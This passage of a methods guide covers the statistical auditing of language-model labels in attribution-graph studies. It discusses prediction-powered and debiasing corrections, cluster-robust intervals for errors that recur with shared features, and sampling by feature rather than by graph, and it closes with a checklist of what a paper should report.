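Their tests used text-annotation tasks. On one about misinformation, a language model's labels were 78% accurate, but 95% intervals computed from those labels alone covered the true share less than 1% of the time. Corrected with 100 expert labels, the intervals covered it 96% of the time. The corrected estimate's typical error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On tasks where the language model was less accurate, the corrected estimates were barely more precise than those from the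 expert labels alone.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that this method often used expert labels more efficiently than prediction-powered inference. The method also produced some anomalous estimates that the study couldn't fully explain, possibly because weighting makes it less stable. If the two methods give very different estimates from the same audit, a researcher should find out why before choosing one.

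### When a few features carry the claim

All the standard errors so far assume independent graphs, but a wrong label recurs wherever its feature does. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, studied this problem in television news, where a face-recognition program identifies politicians and its errors cluster. The standard tuned method's 95% intervals covered the true value less than 60% of the time. Broska and Howes's version adds up the errors within each cluster and computes the variance from the totals, which can restore the intended coverage. A cluster can include both audited and unaudited items. For attribution graphs, a cluster would be all the graphs that depend on the same feature.

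The audit should also sample by feature rather than by graph. Suppose that 20 features, each in 50 graphs, account for every hit in a set of 1,000 graphs. With a random sample of 200 graphs, the auditor would judge each of the 20 labels about ten times. It makes more sense to check every feature on perhaps five prompts, in case its label fits some and not others. That takes 100 judgements and ensures that every feature is checked.

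With 300 features, the auditor has to sample. The auditor can draw features with probability proportional to the number of graphs they appear in, then take the same number of graphs for each. This gives every graph the same chance of selection and makes the most common features almost certain to be included. It is usually better to take many features with few graphs each. If errors within a feature have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, 180 graphs carry as much information as 90 independent graphs when they come from 60 features, but only as much as 17 when they come from nine.

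An auditor who samples only features labelled "Texas" can find false hits but not misses. To find misses, the auditor must also sample features from graphs without a hit, whatever their labels.

A graph can contain several features for one concept, so clusters defined by single features overlap. The researcher can instead use larger clusters that share few features, such as all the prompts about one state. This fails for a feature like "say a capital", which may be active in every graph. All the graphs then form one cluster, and a standard error cannot be computed from one cluster. The auditor can still check that feature's label directly, but the claim should then cover only that feature in that dictionary. Cluster-robust intervals also require many clusters, so with 20 features, thoroughly checking every label is safer than relying on the intervals.

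### What to report

A paper that pools graphs by label should report:

- the claim, the prompts it covers, the matching rule, and whether the researchers fixed the rule before the audit;
- the explainer, its instructions, and whether it saw the prompts;
- how the researchers drew the audit sample, with each graph's chance of selection;
- the reference standard, what the judges could see, and how often two judges agreed, both overall and on graphs where either found the concept;
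- for each group, the number of audited graphs in each of the four combinations of hit or no hit and present or absent;
- the uncorrected share, the share from the audit alone, and the corrected share with its interval and method;
- the number of features behind the claim, the share of graphs that depend on the most common one, and whether the interval allows for this.
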